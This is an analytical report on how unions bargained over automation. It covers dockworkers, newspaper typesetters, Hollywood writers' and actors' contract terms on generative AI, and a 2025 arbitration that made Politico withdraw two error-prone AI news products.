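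Over the first six years, cargo per hour rose by 40%, but trade grew faster, so the men worked more hours than before. Labour cost per ton barely changed, because pay rose about as fast as output. The employers gained mainly by getting ships back to sea sooner. Time's *Labor* describes a ship that had once taken six days to unload its cars and could now dock, unload and leave in seven hours. Keesling cites an estimate that puts the employers' net gain at $120 million by 1966. By that estimate, the workers' fund came to between a fifth and a quarter of the gain, depending on whether the $120 million already excludes the fund.

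The union dropped the earnings guarantee in its 1966 contract, just before its members needed it. Containers then spread, and cargo handled per hour quadrupled between 1966 and 1977. The contract provided $34.5 million over five years to encourage older men to leave. A man of 62 with 25 years' service could retire with $13,000. For each month he stayed on after qualifying for the full sum, he lost $83.33 of it, up to a total of $3,000.

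By 1971 work was scarce, and about 15,000 longshoremen began a strike that closed the coast's ports for 134 days. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1974), the central issue was containers and who had the right to pack and unpack them. The settlement guaranteed 36 hours' pay a week to fully registered men and 18 to class B men, but capped the employers' liability at $5.2 million a year. It also charged $1 a ton on containers that other workers packed near the ports, but a federal judge ruled the charge illegal within months. The 1973 contract let employers shrink the registered workforce only by not replacing men who retired, resigned or died.

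The longshoremen who stayed did well. Labour cost per hour nearly quadrupled between 1960 and 1977, while American consumer prices roughly doubled. Labour cost per ton fell by about two thirds after inflation, so employers and their customers also gained. The losers are harder to count, because they are people who would have become longshoremen if there had still been 24 million hours of work a year. Some members gained far more than others. FoundSF's *Why the 1971-72 ILWU Strike Failed*, a critical account from the left, complains that employers hired skilled machine operators full time. These "steady men" worked long hours for high earnings, even though the hiring hall had been set up to share work equally.

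The 1960s boom in trade with Asia would have favoured the Pacific ports under almost any labour agreement, so the deal may not explain their growth. Air Freight News (2023) does credit the deal, and says that union resistance kept the East and Gulf coasts from getting the same benefit.

The union sold one set of rules in the 1960 agreement and others later. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Contract Highlights* says its members, the employers, gained the right to bring in modern technology in 2002 and the right to automate in 2008, in return for better pay and pensions and new workforce guarantees. It puts recent earnings at $252,000 for clerks and $359,000 for foremen. In December 2021 the association's members employed more than 15,500 registered workers, including clerks and foremen. Employers still have to pay the union for each new right because it still has a workforce and a claim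 to the work.

### New York's typesetters

A newspaper is even more vulnerable to a strike than a port, because nobody will buy a day-old paper. Typographical Union No. 6, known as "Big Six", represented the men who set New York's newspapers on Linotype machines, which cast lines of type from molten metal. Its president, Bertram Powers, led a 114-day strike in 1962 and 1963 over the move to automated typesetting, according to his obituary in The New York Sun. *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away* reports that the publishers bargained away their right to new forms of automation in the talks that followed.

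The union did offer to sell the right to automate, but its price could make a useful machine unprofitable. When the New York Post tried to install a typesetting computer, the union asked for half of the savings in wages, and the publisher, Dorothy Schiff, gave up the machine, according to Time's *Unions*. Half of the wage savings can exceed the net gain, because the paper also has to pay for the machine. Schiff also said the Post was too short of money to pay anything. The journalists' union worried that the typesetters would drive more papers out of business. Four of the city's seven big dailies closed between 1963 and 1967, though television and the move to the suburbs were also hurting them.

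By 1974, newspapers elsewhere had moved to electronic typesetting, some by agreement with their unions and some by breaking them. That July, members of Big Six voted 1,009 to 41 for an eleven-year contract that let the Times and the Daily News automate fully, according to Time's *The Press*. In exchange, the publishers guaranteed the jobs of 1,785 employees and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the Times, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. The Times set its last issue on Linotypes on 2 July 1978.

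The paper had first aimed to computerise in 1964, so the change came 14 years late. The union was not responsible for the whole delay, because early systems were much less capable than those of 1978, and the last four years came after the union had agreed to the change.

The guarantee covered individual typesetters, so publishers did not have to replace those who left, and with the work gone they had no reason to. If the 1,785 had been spread evenly between the ages of 25 and 65, and all had stayed until 65, about 890 would have remained in 1994 and none by 2014. The number would have fallen faster with an older workforce or a generous buyout. The publishers paid for the deal by keeping more typesetters than they needed, a cost that shrank every year. The deal gave nothing to young people who might have entered the trade.

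Other newspaper deals worked the same way. During a 1978 strike, the Times and the Daily News agreed in principle to guarantee jobs for all "regular" pressmen in return for the right to reduce their number, as The Harvard Crimson's *N.Y. Papers and Union Accept Basic Principles* (1978) reported. The guarantee excluded casual staff. In Detroit, lifetime guarantees outlasted a bitter strike in the 1990s. The newspapers there later offered about 90 typesetters $70,000 each to retire early, plus health cover for at least some years, according to their parent union, CWA. Employers would not have offered that much unless the guarantees still bound them, decades after machines had taken over the work.

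### Wapping

London's newspapers show what could happen without such a deal. Print unions there had kept old methods and large crews into the 1980s. News International, Rupert Murdoch's British company, published The Times, The Sunday Times, The Sun and the News of the World. It equipped a new plant at Wapping in east London with computerised typesetting and arranged for members of the electricians' union to help run it. In January 1986, after talks with the print unions failed, about 5,500 production workers went on strike. The company dismissed them and moved all four papers to Wapping within days.

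The strikers picketed the plant for about a year, but the papers kept coming out. The company delivered them by road, which bypassed railway workers who might have refused to carry them, and new laws exposed unions to heavy penalties if they widened the dispute. The print unions gave up in February 1987. Their members received compensation but did not get their jobs back.

Printers in both New York and London had leverage because their employers couldn't publish without them. News International ended that dependence before it broke with its unions. The two cases don't cleanly show the effect of an agreement, because they were twelve years apart. By 1986 journalists could type straight into the system, which made typesetters easier to do without, and British law had turned against strikers. The old trade disappeared in both cities, but New York's agreement gave its typesetters time, at their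 employer's expense, while London's printers lost their jobs within days.

### The East and Gulf coast ports

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas under one master contract, so it can close every major port on the East and Gulf coasts at once. In October 2024, 45,000 of them struck for three days, returning to work after employers agreed to raise top pay from $39 to $63 an hour over six years, as Fortune (2025) reported. The union and employers did not settle their dispute over automation until January. Donald Trump, then president-elect, had met the union's leaders in December and spoken out against port automation, according to The Maritime Executive. The union's president, Harold Daggett, later gave Trump "full credit" for the contract, according to FreightWaves' *Port employers follow ILA, praise Trump for new union contract, avoiding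 strike*.

The *Master Contract* with the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), the employers' group, is more of a compromise than the "full protections against automation" Daggett said it gave. It bans fully automated terminals and equipment only if they are "devoid of human interaction", and the previous contract already barred full automation. It also bans remote-controlled cranes for lifting containers between ship and shore. Any other change goes through a procedure, unless both sides agree that it is too minor to affect staffing.

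An employer must notify the union before it buys a new system and say how many people will work with it. The employer and the local union then have 120 days to agree. If they fail, a joint national committee has 30 days to resolve the dispute before it goes to an arbitrator, whose decision binds both sides. The process takes about seven months, plus the time for the hearing. The union can therefore negotiate before the employer has committed its money, but it has no veto. An employer that breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day, and if it refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labour.

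The hardest argument was over the rail-mounted cranes that stack containers in the yard. Daggett's son Dennis, a senior officer of the union, wrote in December 2024 that 95% of these cranes' work was fully automated, according to Recycling Today. The contract allows new cranes and remote control, but a union operator must control each container's vertical and horizontal movement. When the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time, each crane must have its own operator. Cranes already in use may keep operating as before.

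The rule of one operator per crane protects jobs differently from the deals of 1960 and 1974. It covers whoever holds the post, including people not yet hired, so its cost does not fall away as today's dockworkers retire. If better software let one person run four cranes, the employer would have to keep three extra operators for as long as the rule lasted. New dockworkers do start on much lower pay. Since October 2026 the starting rate has been $30 an hour and the top rate $54, and a newcomer needs four years of at least 800 hours each to reach the top rate. The automation terms expire with the contract on 30 September 2030, when employers can try to buy them out. Cranes ordered now will last well beyond that date, so buyers have to guess at the terms of the next contract.

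The same contract contains a much older charge on displacement. In November 1960, a month after the Pacific deal, arbitrators in New York ordered shipping companies to pay up to $1 a ton on containers that other workers had packed away from the pier. Employers still pay it, along with charges added since, partly for health care. The total reached $5.45 a ton in 2018, according to the Federal Maritime Commission's *USMX-ILA Master Contract Memorandum of Settlement*. The original dollar now pays for annual bonuses to dockworkers, most of whom were born after containers arrived. The charge can drive cargo away. In 2015 the union and employers cut the total from $5.10 to 55 cents on Caribbean cargo at southern ports because the full rate made it hard for carriers to compete.

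### Do labour rules make American ports less productive?

Port operators say that American ports are falling behind more automated ones in Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore (Fortune, 2025). The best evidence that labour rules can hold a port back comes from the Pacific coast in the early 1960s, where the rules changed before containers had taken over. The economist Paul Hartman, whose estimates Keesling cites, found that productivity was about 20% above its 1960 level by 1963 and 32% above it by 1964, and thought the end of restrictive rules was the most important cause. If the rule change caused the whole increase, the old rules had been holding productivity to about three quarters of what it could have been. Some of the gain may have come from new machinery or better management, however, because there was no similar coast with unchanged rules for comparison.

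The evidence on today's ports is weaker. The employers' main example, in USMX's *How Port Modernization Is Critical to Supporting the Future* (2024), is a terminal that could handle 775,000 containers with its old equipment and nearly doubled its volume with rail-mounted cranes. Its daily workforce also grew, from about 600 to nearly 1,200. This is good evidence that the cranes don't destroy jobs, at least at a terminal that can attract plenty of new cargo. The cranes let the terminal handle more containers per acre, which matters a great deal at ports with no room to expand, but the number of containers per worker hardly changed.

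The union replies that the international rankings compare different kinds of port. Singapore mostly moves containers from one ship to another, while an American port has to transfer most of them to trucks and trains. ILA's *Longshoremen Newsletter* (2026) adds that automated terminals cost billions of dollars, and that no independent global study has allowed for truck congestion, equipment failures and the other complications of a port that serves its own hinterland. The union has a stake in the dispute, but its point about ship-to-ship hubs is sound. A port can have fast cranes and still be slow because trucks queue at the gate. The contract also obliges dockworkers to work nights, weekends and holidays when management requires it, so it does not force ports to close at night.

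Employers on the Pacific coast have had the right to automate since 2008, which allows a partial test of whether union consent is the only obstacle. They have gone ahead with several projects, but many of their terminals still use conventional equipment, so the price of the equipment and the layout of the sites probably matter too. Labour rules may still be part of the reason, because employers obtained the right to automate by giving workforce guarantees, which reduce how much a machine can save.

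## Hollywood writers and actors: contract limits on generative AI, 2023 to 2026

Generative AI produces text, images, voices or video based on patterns in its training material. Film and television companies had barely begun to use it when Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike in 2023, partly to control its use. Like the Pacific coast dockworkers in 1960, they bargained before their employers had spent much on the new technology. Unlike the dockworkers, they did not sell employers the right to replace them. Their contracts let studios use AI for many purposes but protect writers' fees and actors' control over digital copies of themselves.

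### Why the studios had to bargain

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) negotiates one agreement for film and television writers with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the major studios, streaming services and many production companies. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, has its own agreement with the AMPTP. Together the two agreements cover nearly all the scripted film and television that the big American companies make in the United States. Both unions forbid members to work for companies that have not signed, so a producer who wants experienced writers or well-known actors usually has to sign. Disney, Netflix and the other big companies accept the same AI terms, so none can undercut the others with looser ones.

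A strike by actors stops filming the same day, while a strike by writers takes late-night comedy off the air at once but hurts drama more slowly, because studios can shoot scripts they already have. Studios are less vulnerable to strikes than newspapers, because they can keep selling old and foreign programmes during a strike. That may be one reason the 2023 strikes lasted so long. The writers stayed out for 148 days, from May to September, and the actors for 118, from July to November. The two unions had not been on strike together since 1960.

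Both strikes were also about pay and about how much streaming services pay for reusing programmes. Fortune (2023) reported that the studios said it was too early to make rules on AI and preferred to wait until the 2026 talks. The strikes therefore brought the rules forward by about three years. But a writer in steady work would have lost 40% of a year's pay during the 148-day writers' strike. A 5% raise won only because of the strike would take eight years to make up that loss.

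### AI text and the writer's fee

Revising a script pays much less than writing one. Writers feared that studios would generate first drafts with AI and hire writers only to revise them, according to *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023), from a Harvard law journal. The 2023 Writers Guild of America (WGA) contract removes that saving. If a studio gives a writer an AI-generated screenplay, it must pay and credit that person as the first writer, according to the WGA's member guide, *Artificial Intelligence*. The studio must also disclose that the material came from AI.

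Credit determines residuals, the payments writers receive when a programme is reused. For an hour-long, high-budget streaming drama, the base for calculating residuals until May 2027 is $30,398 for story and script together and $21,058 for the script alone (WGA, 2026). If an AI outline could count as the story, a writer who turned it into a script might lose 31% of the base. The 2026 agreement makes this loss less likely, because a writer credited with the script now gets the full amount when no other writer has a story credit.

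The rule removes only the savings that come from paying a writer less. A studio can still generate 50 outlines with AI in an afternoon and commission a script from the best one. It can also use AI to read submissions or guess which ideas will sell. The rule also exempts AI text already published or exploited, so a studio that bought the rights to an AI-written novel already on sale could apparently treat it as source material, like any other novel.

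Writers may use AI if the company agrees, but the company cannot require it, so writers can refuse to adopt it in their own work. Who gains from voluntary use depends on how the studio pays them. A writer who earns a fixed fee per script keeps the time saved by finishing early, while one paid by the week may get fewer weeks of work.

Staffing rules limit that second possibility. Many streaming series must employ at least two writers during production in addition to the showrunner, who runs the writing staff. Each post lasts 20 weeks or the length of production, whichever is shorter, though several writers can share it. The requirement applies only when the company films entirely in the United States or Canada. Like the dockworkers' minimum crew, it protects jobs regardless of what the technology can do, and it could become costly if AI makes one of the posts unnecessary.

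### Copies of actors

A digital replica is a computer-made copy of a performer's voice or likeness. According to SAG-AFTRA, the 2023 actors' contract requires informed consent and payment for creating and using a replica, even of a dead performer. Producers also need consent if they type a performer's name and features into a generative AI system to get a character that looks like that performer.

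When a studio makes a replica as part of an actor's job and uses it in new scenes, it pays for the days the actor would have worked in person. If the actor earns $1,200 a day and the scenes would have taken five days, the studio owes $6,000, even if the scan took an hour. The studio can still save a great deal on crew, sets and travel, so the rule protects the actor's pay but not that of others who would have worked on the scenes.

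The 2026 contract addresses several weak points in the 2023 terms. The table is based on the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

| Use of a replica | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The replica already exists, for example because the actor made it | Consent, with pay open to negotiation | Consent, at least the daily minimum, and residuals where an actor would earn them |
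| The studio builds the replica from footage, without a scan | Not explicitly covered | Same protections as a scanned replica |
| The studio alters a performance within what was "scripted" | No new consent, and no definition of which script counts | No new consent, but only a script the actor had received by the last day of performing the scene counts |
| The studio dubs the actor into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed if filming starts in July 2027 or later |

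The second row shows how quickly a contract clause about technology can become outdated. The 2023 negotiators were thinking largely of replicas made by scanning actors in a booth, but by 2026 a studio could build one from film it had already shot.

Consent protects the performer whom a studio copies, but not the performer who would otherwise have got the job. In 2025 the video game *Fortnite* introduced a Darth Vader who spoke in an AI version of James Earl Jones's voice, with the agreement of the late actor's family. SAG-AFTRA still filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, arguing that the company had replaced union work without bargaining. Other performers had been earning money by imitating that voice. This conflict will arise more often as more stars license replicas, since a single star can now appear in several productions at once.

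The charge came during a strike by video game performers that ran from July 2024 until the summer of 2025. Much of the dispute concerned performers who supply movement for characters that look nothing like them. The union said the companies' offer would leave some of them unprotected because nobody could recognise them in the finished game. Members ratified a new agreement in July 2025. *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, identifies AI as the area of notable change. The agreement requires consent and disclosure for replicas, and during a strike it lets performers suspend their consent to the creation of new material.

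The film and television contract gained a similar protection in 2026, which bars producers from using a replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the performer could refuse to work. This may matter more in the long run than any of the payment terms. News International defeated its printers because it had built a plant that could publish without them, and a library of actors' replicas could likewise let a studio keep producing during an actors' strike. The rule does not cover synthetic performers, which are not replicas of any particular person.

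### Notice when studios sell training material

Both unions settled in 2026 without a strike. The writers' agreement runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030, and 90.38% of those voting approved it, according to WGA (2026). It keeps the 2023 terms on AI and adds one requirement, that a company notify the guild in writing if it licenses scripts for training a generative AI system.

The contract imposes this duty only when the buyer is an outside company unaffiliated with the studio, the studio receives compensation, the system is commercially available to the public, and the purpose of the training is to create new outputs. A studio that trains its own model on its own scripts does not have to give notice. Apparently, neither does a studio that hires an AI company to build a private model. Lionsgate made such an arrangement in 2024, when it let the AI company Runway train a custom model on its film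 and television library.

When notice is due, the guild can ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any". In its online guide, the guild describes the notice itself as including any remuneration for writers, which goes further than the contract. The contract gives writers a right to ask for money, but not to receive it or to block the licence. It does not require notice before the company signs, so the guild may learn of a licence afterwards and have to bargain over money the studio already has.

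Actors got almost identical terms for recordings of their performances. SAG-AFTRA had already gone further in advertising, where the union says its 2025 commercials contract included its first restrictions on using performers' work to train generative AI. Advertisers may have agreed more easily because they seldom own large libraries of valuable drama, but this is a guess.

Neither of the 2026 film and television contracts settles the larger dispute over AI companies that copied scripts and films without a licence. Studios usually own the copyright in the scripts they commission, so writers often cannot sue. The guild wrote to seven studio chiefs in December 2024 urging them to stop what it calls theft, and has since supported copyright holders in court, including in The New York Times's case against Microsoft and OpenAI. If the studios won such cases, they could sell licences to AI companies,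 and writers would then need a better contract clause than their current one.

Writers used most of their bargaining strength on issues other than AI. According to the WGA, the guild's health fund was short of money because costs had risen 13% a year and fewer members had jobs. The companies agreed to contribute a projected $280 million more over four years, and members accepted higher premiums and a higher earnings threshold for coverage. The Ankler (2026), a Hollywood newsletter, concluded that AI "largely got a pass". The shortage of work thus helped drain the health fund and left writers less able to afford another strike to demand more.

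### Performers who do not exist

The actors' main gain in 2026 concerned synthetic performers, which the contract calls "Synthetics". It defines a Synthetic as a character that generative AI creates for a role in which the producer has hired no human. To qualify, the character must clearly seem to be a real actor, but must not be recognisable as a particular person or be voiced by a human. The best-known example is Tilly Norwood, an AI "actress" that a London company unveiled in 2025.

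SAG-AFTRA had been expected to ask for what the industry called the Tilly Tax, which would have required a producer using a synthetic performer to pay into a union fund what a human would have earned. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reported that the studios refused. Two studio sources called the payment a nonstarter because the studios still saw synthetic performers as hypothetical.

Suppose a role pays $100,000 and a synthetic version costs $20,000. The $100,000 tax would raise the cost of the synthetic to $120,000, so a producer would use it only if it added at least $20,000 of value that a human could not. This is a very high charge on displacement. In the earlier analysis, the ideal charge equaled the worker's rent. An actor who could earn $60,000 in another job has a rent of $40,000, and a charge of that size would let the producer use the synthetic and save $40,000. Few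 actors, however, would consider the other job an adequate replacement.

The studios accepted limits on using synthetics instead of a charge for using them. They stated that they do not intend to use a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production. Before using one, they must notify the union and bargain. They must also show that the synthetic adds value compared with a replica of a real actor, who would have to consent and be paid. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that this comparison should rule out most uses because replicas can do nearly everything synthetics can. For example, a replica can perform a stunt that is too dangerous for a human.

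If the two sides cannot agree, the union can take the producer to arbitration. The contract does not define "significant additional value", so nobody knows how an arbitrator would read it. Crabtree-Ireland argues that this uncertainty is itself a deterrent, but its effect depends on the damages. In the example, the synthetic saves the producer $80,000. If the producer thinks there is an even chance of losing and having to pay the actor's $100,000 fee, the expected cost is $50,000 and the gamble is worth taking. With possible damages of $200,000, the expected cost would rise to $100,000, which is more than the producer would save. The union therefore benefits from the contract allowing damages above what the actor would have earned, although it does not guarantee them.

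Delay should also deter producers. Crabtree-Ireland expects negotiation and arbitration to take about a month, which is a long time for a production that has booked a crew and a studio. But a large company could plan for that month, and after one favourable ruling it would know what to argue next time. The rule will probably be strongest in its first years, before arbitrators have interpreted it.

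The contract's definition of a synthetic also has gaps. It covers neither a generated face with a human voice nor a talking dragon. Some of these uses will trigger the replica rules or give work to a voice actor, but others may do neither.

### Work outside the agreements

Different crafts got very different terms from many of the same companies. The directors' 2026 agreement reinforces their authority over AI-generated footage, adds disclosure requirements and sets up employer-funded training, according to *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* by Jackson Lewis, a law firm that represents employers. Lang (2026) reported in *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections* that actors who voice television cartoons reached a deal with expanded AI protections in the autumn of 2026.

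Animation artists have weaker terms. The Animation Guild's 2024 contract gives them notice and consultation, but studios can still require them to use AI tools. Most writers of animated television work under the same guild's contracts, so they usually lack the right to refuse AI tools that the WGA won for its members. Most visual effects artists have no union contract, although image and video generators are closer to their daily work than to an actor's. This suggests that protection has depended on bargaining power rather than exposure to the technology. A strike by animators does not stop filming, and studios can send much of their work to firms abroad.

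New kinds of production may also develop outside the main terms. Micro-dramas, which are serials with very short episodes filmed vertically for phones, currently come under a separate set of terms with negotiable pay. If a big studio begins to make them in earnest, SAG-AFTRA may ask to discuss terms. If the talks fail, it may publish recommendations for actors who negotiate on their own. None of these terms bind companies that never signed with the unions, including many abroad, and the firm behind Tilly Norwood did not need a Hollywood studio to create it.

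Even an industry-wide agreement, which stops the studios from undercutting each other, can't stop a newcomer with a cheaper way of making something that audiences will watch instead. This gives the studios a reason to keep their contracts flexible and the unions a reason to organise the newcomers.

### How anyone would know

Actors can often see a breach of the replica rules on screen, such as a scene they never played, and complain. AI writing is much harder to detect. An executive can paste a program's suggestions into an email of notes, or retype a generated outline, and the writer who receives it may have no way to tell. The duty to disclose works only if the people who prepared the material know where it came from and admit it.

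The guild relies heavily on its members to report AI use. It asks anyone who has been told to use AI, or been given AI-generated material, to contact its research department, but freelancers who hope for another job from the same producer have a reason to keep quiet. The guild also tells writers to refuse AI transcription of pitch meetings, because a transcript gives the company written material for free.

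Each company must meet with the guild at least twice a year, if the guild asks, to discuss the company's current and planned uses of AI. These meetings can be confidential, so members may never learn what their representatives are told. The contract also preserves the guild's legal right to request information it needs to enforce the AI terms. This is useful because American labour law may now make it easier for employers to argue that a union has waived its rights.

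There is little public evidence of enforcement. The guild's AI page, updated in November 2026, lists court briefs, consultations and bills it has supported, but no arbitration award under its AI clauses. The absence of an award does not show that studios have complied, because the page mainly lists policy work and unions settle many grievances privately. However, the page offers writers and studios no published ruling on how the 2023 terms apply to a disputed case.

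### Fewer jobs, mostly for other reasons

Work in Hollywood has fallen sharply since the first AI clauses took effect. The WGA counted 1,819 television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season, 42% fewer than in the season before.

| Year | Shooting days in Los Angeles |
| --- | --- |
| 2022 | 36,792 |
| 2023 | 24,873 |
| 2024 | 23,480 |
| 2025 | 19,694 |

AI is a poor explanation for most of the decline. The largest drop came in 2023, when strikes stopped production for months and language models could not write a usable season of television. Studios had also been ordering fewer series after years of spending heavily to attract streaming subscribers. The television network FX counted 599 scripted American series in 2022 and 516 in 2023. If AI had been replacing writers, the number of writers on each series should have fallen as well as the number of series. Staffing rules would hide some of that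 effect, but they could not cause studios to order fewer series.

The later decline in Los Angeles partly reflects work that moved to other states and countries, many of which offer generous tax credits. California more than doubled its own tax credit programme to $750 million a year in 2025 to compete. A series that moves to London drops out of FilmLA's figures even if it employs as many people as before. But the figures would not show the use of AI to shorten post-production or replace a visual effects team, since that work doesn't need a filming permit.

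Mergers are another threat. Bode's *Writers guild stories* reports that in July 2026 the WGA sued to stop Paramount's $111 billion merger with Warner Bros., arguing that the combined company would cut output and hold down writers' pay. The AI clauses offer no protection against any of these threats, because they govern how a studio makes a programme, and the main problem since 2023 has been that studios are making fewer programmes.

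It is also unclear how much AI use the clauses have prevented. Studios were already describing synthetic performers as hypothetical before the 2026 rule, so the rule cannot be credited with keeping them out of films. A useful test would compare the same studios' use of AI in work that the strong clauses cover, such as live-action writing, with their use in animation and effects. The test would be imperfect, because the tools may be better at producing images than at writing stories.

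### Too early or too weak

The studios object to detailed rules because, they argue, nobody can write good ones for uses that do not yet exist. Some evidence supports them, since the 2023 language on scanning needed correcting within three years. A payment fixed in 2023 for synthetic performers might also have been far too high or too low for the technology of 2030. The studios wanted stability as well. They asked the writers for a five-year contract and got four years, Screen Daily reported, and the AMPTP said the writers' deal would support "the industry's long-term stability".

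Cheaper production could benefit workers as well as studios. If AI cuts the cost of a film by a third, a company with a fixed budget can make three films for the former price of two, and some of the extra work would go to writers and actors. Contract rules that stop studios from using AI to save on writers' and actors' pay reduce this effect, and may push the cheapest projects towards producers outside the agreements. The argument is weaker if audiences watch a fixed number of hours, because the third film then takes viewers from the other two.

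Many members thought the rules did too little. Fran Drescher, then president of SAG-AFTRA, called consent and payment for replicas a "deal breaker" in 2023, but the actors Justine Bateman and Matthew Modine were among those who voted against the 2023 contract over AI, according to Fortune (2023). Crabtree-Ireland called the concerns legitimate but said the terms were the best the union could get from these companies at that time. An actor who badly needs a job may not feel free to refuse consent. The 2026 contract requires producers to have a business reason for requesting a scan, but they don't have to volunteer that reason when they hire the actor.

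Low turnout makes the 2026 contract votes harder to interpret than the winning margins suggest. The actors approved their contract with 91.42% of the vote, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026), but only 19.3% of eligible members voted, so fewer than 18% of eligible members voted for it. Among writers, 4,738 of more than 11,000 members voted, compared with roughly 9,000 after the strike in 2023. Members who are content with a deal often do not vote, but neither do those who have effectively left the industry, as many had after three years of contraction.

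The actors gave up the right to strike over AI until 2030, which RedShark News' *SAG-AFTRA AI deal* suggests may prove to be their biggest concession. The contract runs four years, a year longer than usual, because the studios proposed it. That is a long time for a contract about software that changes every few months. If a studio finds a profitable use of AI in 2027 that the negotiators did not foresee, the unions can ask for a meeting, look for grounds for a grievance in the existing clauses or go to the press, but they cannot threaten to stop production until 2030.

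## Politico: an arbitrator enforces a newsroom's AI clause

There is little public evidence of how well Hollywood's AI clauses work in a dispute, but a newsroom's clause has been through a full one. In November 2025 an arbitrator found that Politico, an American political news company, had broken its contract with its journalists by launching two AI products, and the company later agreed to give up both. The journalists won through grievance arbitration, a private hearing in which a neutral person decides whether an employer broke a collective agreement.

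### What the contract required

Politico's journalists unionised in October 2021 and reached a first contract after 20 months of talks, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO and E&E News staffers ink first contract*. Their union, the PEN Guild, then represented more than 270 people at Politico and E&E News, its energy and environment publication. The contract, published by the union's local branch, the Washington-Baltimore News Guild (2024), runs from 1 February 2024 to 31 January 2027. Its article on AI begins, "POLITICO may adopt new AI technology."

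If a new AI tool will "materially and substantively impact" journalists' duties, or may lead to layoffs, Politico must give the union 60 days' notice and, on request, bargain in good faith over the effects. If the 60 days pass without a deal, the company may go ahead on its own final terms. Under a separate rule, AI that assists newsgathering must comply with Politico's standards of journalistic ethics and "involve human oversight". This rule applies for as long as the tool is in use, even if the 60 days pass without a deal.

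The article also barred layoffs caused by AI for the first 15 months, except among staff still on probation. For the rest of the contract, Politico must try to make any AI-related cuts by not replacing people who leave. Anyone it does lay off because of AI gets ten weeks' pay on top of ordinary severance, so a journalist with six years' service would get 22 weeks instead of 12. The extra pay adds little to the cost of replacing someone with AI, because Politico would recover it in ten weeks if the tool saved that person's whole salary.

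Elsewhere the contract lets management change methods and technologies as it likes, and neither side has to bargain over new matters while the contract runs. Without the AI article, the union would probably have had no right to bargain over either product. It had also promised not to strike during those three years, so it depended on arbitration to enforce the terms. A complaint goes through two rounds of meetings with management, then to an arbitrator from an agreed panel of five. The arbitrator's decision is binding but may not add to the contract or change it.

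### Two products and their errors

Live Summaries ran during the Democratic National Convention in August 2024 and the vice-presidential debate that October. The software took in a live feed of each event and wrote updates for the top of Politico's homepage. The union alleged that one summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's stylebook bars, and misattributed political actions (Roush, 2025, *Politico/E&E News reporters go to arbitration over AI*). It also said the company removed the errors quietly, without following its usual corrections procedure. MediaPost's *AI Fail* describes the software as nominally under editors' control but so fast that they could barely keep up.

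Politico developed the other product, Capitol AI Report-Builder, with the company Capitol AI and launched it in March 2025. It served subscribers to Politico Pro, a paid service for people who follow policy professionally. A subscriber could ask about a policy subject and get a 500-word report with a headline and citations to Politico journalists' articles. No editor read the reports. One treated *Roe v. Wade*, the abortion ruling that the Supreme Court overturned in 2022, as if it were still law. The tool also made up lobbying causes for groups that do not exist, including a "Basket Weavers Guild", according to TokenRing (2025).

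Most of these examples came from the union, which had an incentive to pick the worst ones, and they do not show how often the tools were wrong. But management's own witness did not defend the reports' accuracy.

### The engineers' defence

That witness was Joe Schatz, Politico's deputy editor-in-chief, who testified in July 2025. Asked whether he would publish some of Report-Builder's faulty output as articles, he said that the information "does not reflect reality, so in that sense, no", according to a transcript obtained by Nieman Lab and cited in *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards* (Roush, 2025). Schatz argued that this did not matter under the contract. He said the tool was "outside the newsroom" and not subject to its standards, because product and engineering teams had built it and journalists did not review its output.

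Management made a different argument for Live Summaries. Workers told Reiber (2025) that the company first described the summaries as mere transcripts, which it said could not affect reporters' jobs because reporters do not do transcription. Reiber's account, *AI in Court*, is sympathetic to the union.

Techdirt's *Politico Management Insists “AI” Shouldn’t Be Held To Any Sort Of Human* calls the engineering argument incoherent, but the contract gave that argument some support. Politico keeps sole discretion over what it publishes and may buy content from outside providers. It must give notice only of AI that changes journalists' duties or may lead to layoffs. Report-Builder arguably did neither if nobody in the newsroom had been writing reports to order for individual subscribers.

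The wording of the oversight rule helps management much less. It covers AI used "by POLITICO or its employees", and the engineers work for Politico too. Its examples of newsgathering include the organisation of information, which fairly describes what Report-Builder did with the archive. Management's defence also implied that the less journalists checked a tool's output, the weaker their claim to have it checked. The defence would have made the rule nearly worthless, since a publisher could escape it by moving any tool to another department.

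### The ruling and the shutdown

The arbitrator ruled for the union on both products on 26 November 2025. According to TokenRing, the arbitrator rejected Politico's narrow view of newsgathering and found it hard to imagine "a more literal example of newsgathering" than capturing a live feed to summarise and publish it. This reasoning is convincing for Live Summaries, because a reporter covering a convention also watches it and writes down what matters. It is less obvious for Report-Builder, which worked from news that reporters had already gathered.

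The arbitrator found that Politico had introduced both products without the required notice or a chance to bargain, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). Politico had published the summaries without human editing, and the reports contained "glaring errors" that would not have met newsroom standards. The arbitrator held that AI "as used in these instances" could not yet match the accuracy and reliability of human work, but did not condemn AI in general.

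This account of the findings comes from the winning side, but management accepted the result. *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025) includes the full statement to staff from the chief executive, Goli Sheikholeslami, and the global editor-in-chief, John Harris. They said they respected the decision and would honour the contract. They also said the company had to adapt quickly because Google, Apple and Meta were now competing directly for its readers' attention.

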